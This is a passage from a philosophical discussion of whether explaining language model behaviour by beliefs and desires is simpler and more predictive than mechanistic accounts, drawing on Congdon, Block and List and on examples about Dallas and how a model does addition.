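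The two sides would still have to agree on how to measure simplicity. "It wants to please the user" is a short explanation, but we can use it only because we already know so much about people who want to please. An eliminativist could fairly object that this knowledge should count towards the explanation's length. A defender could answer that we use the same knowledge to understand thousands of other explanations, so only a small part of it should count towards each one. They could settle this by testing many explanations together and counting the shared knowledge once.

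If attitudes predicted a model's behavior better on such a test, that would not answer Congdon's question about real beliefs, since even Block's machine might do well on it. But List thinks we should call an AI system an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as one, and successful predictions in new situations would be such a reason. Which explanation predicts better might also vary with the subject. A belief about where Dallas is could predict a model's answers about governors and road trips better than any equally short account of word statistics. But a summary of the two parallel routes it uses to add would predict its mistakes in addition better than the belief that it had carried the one.
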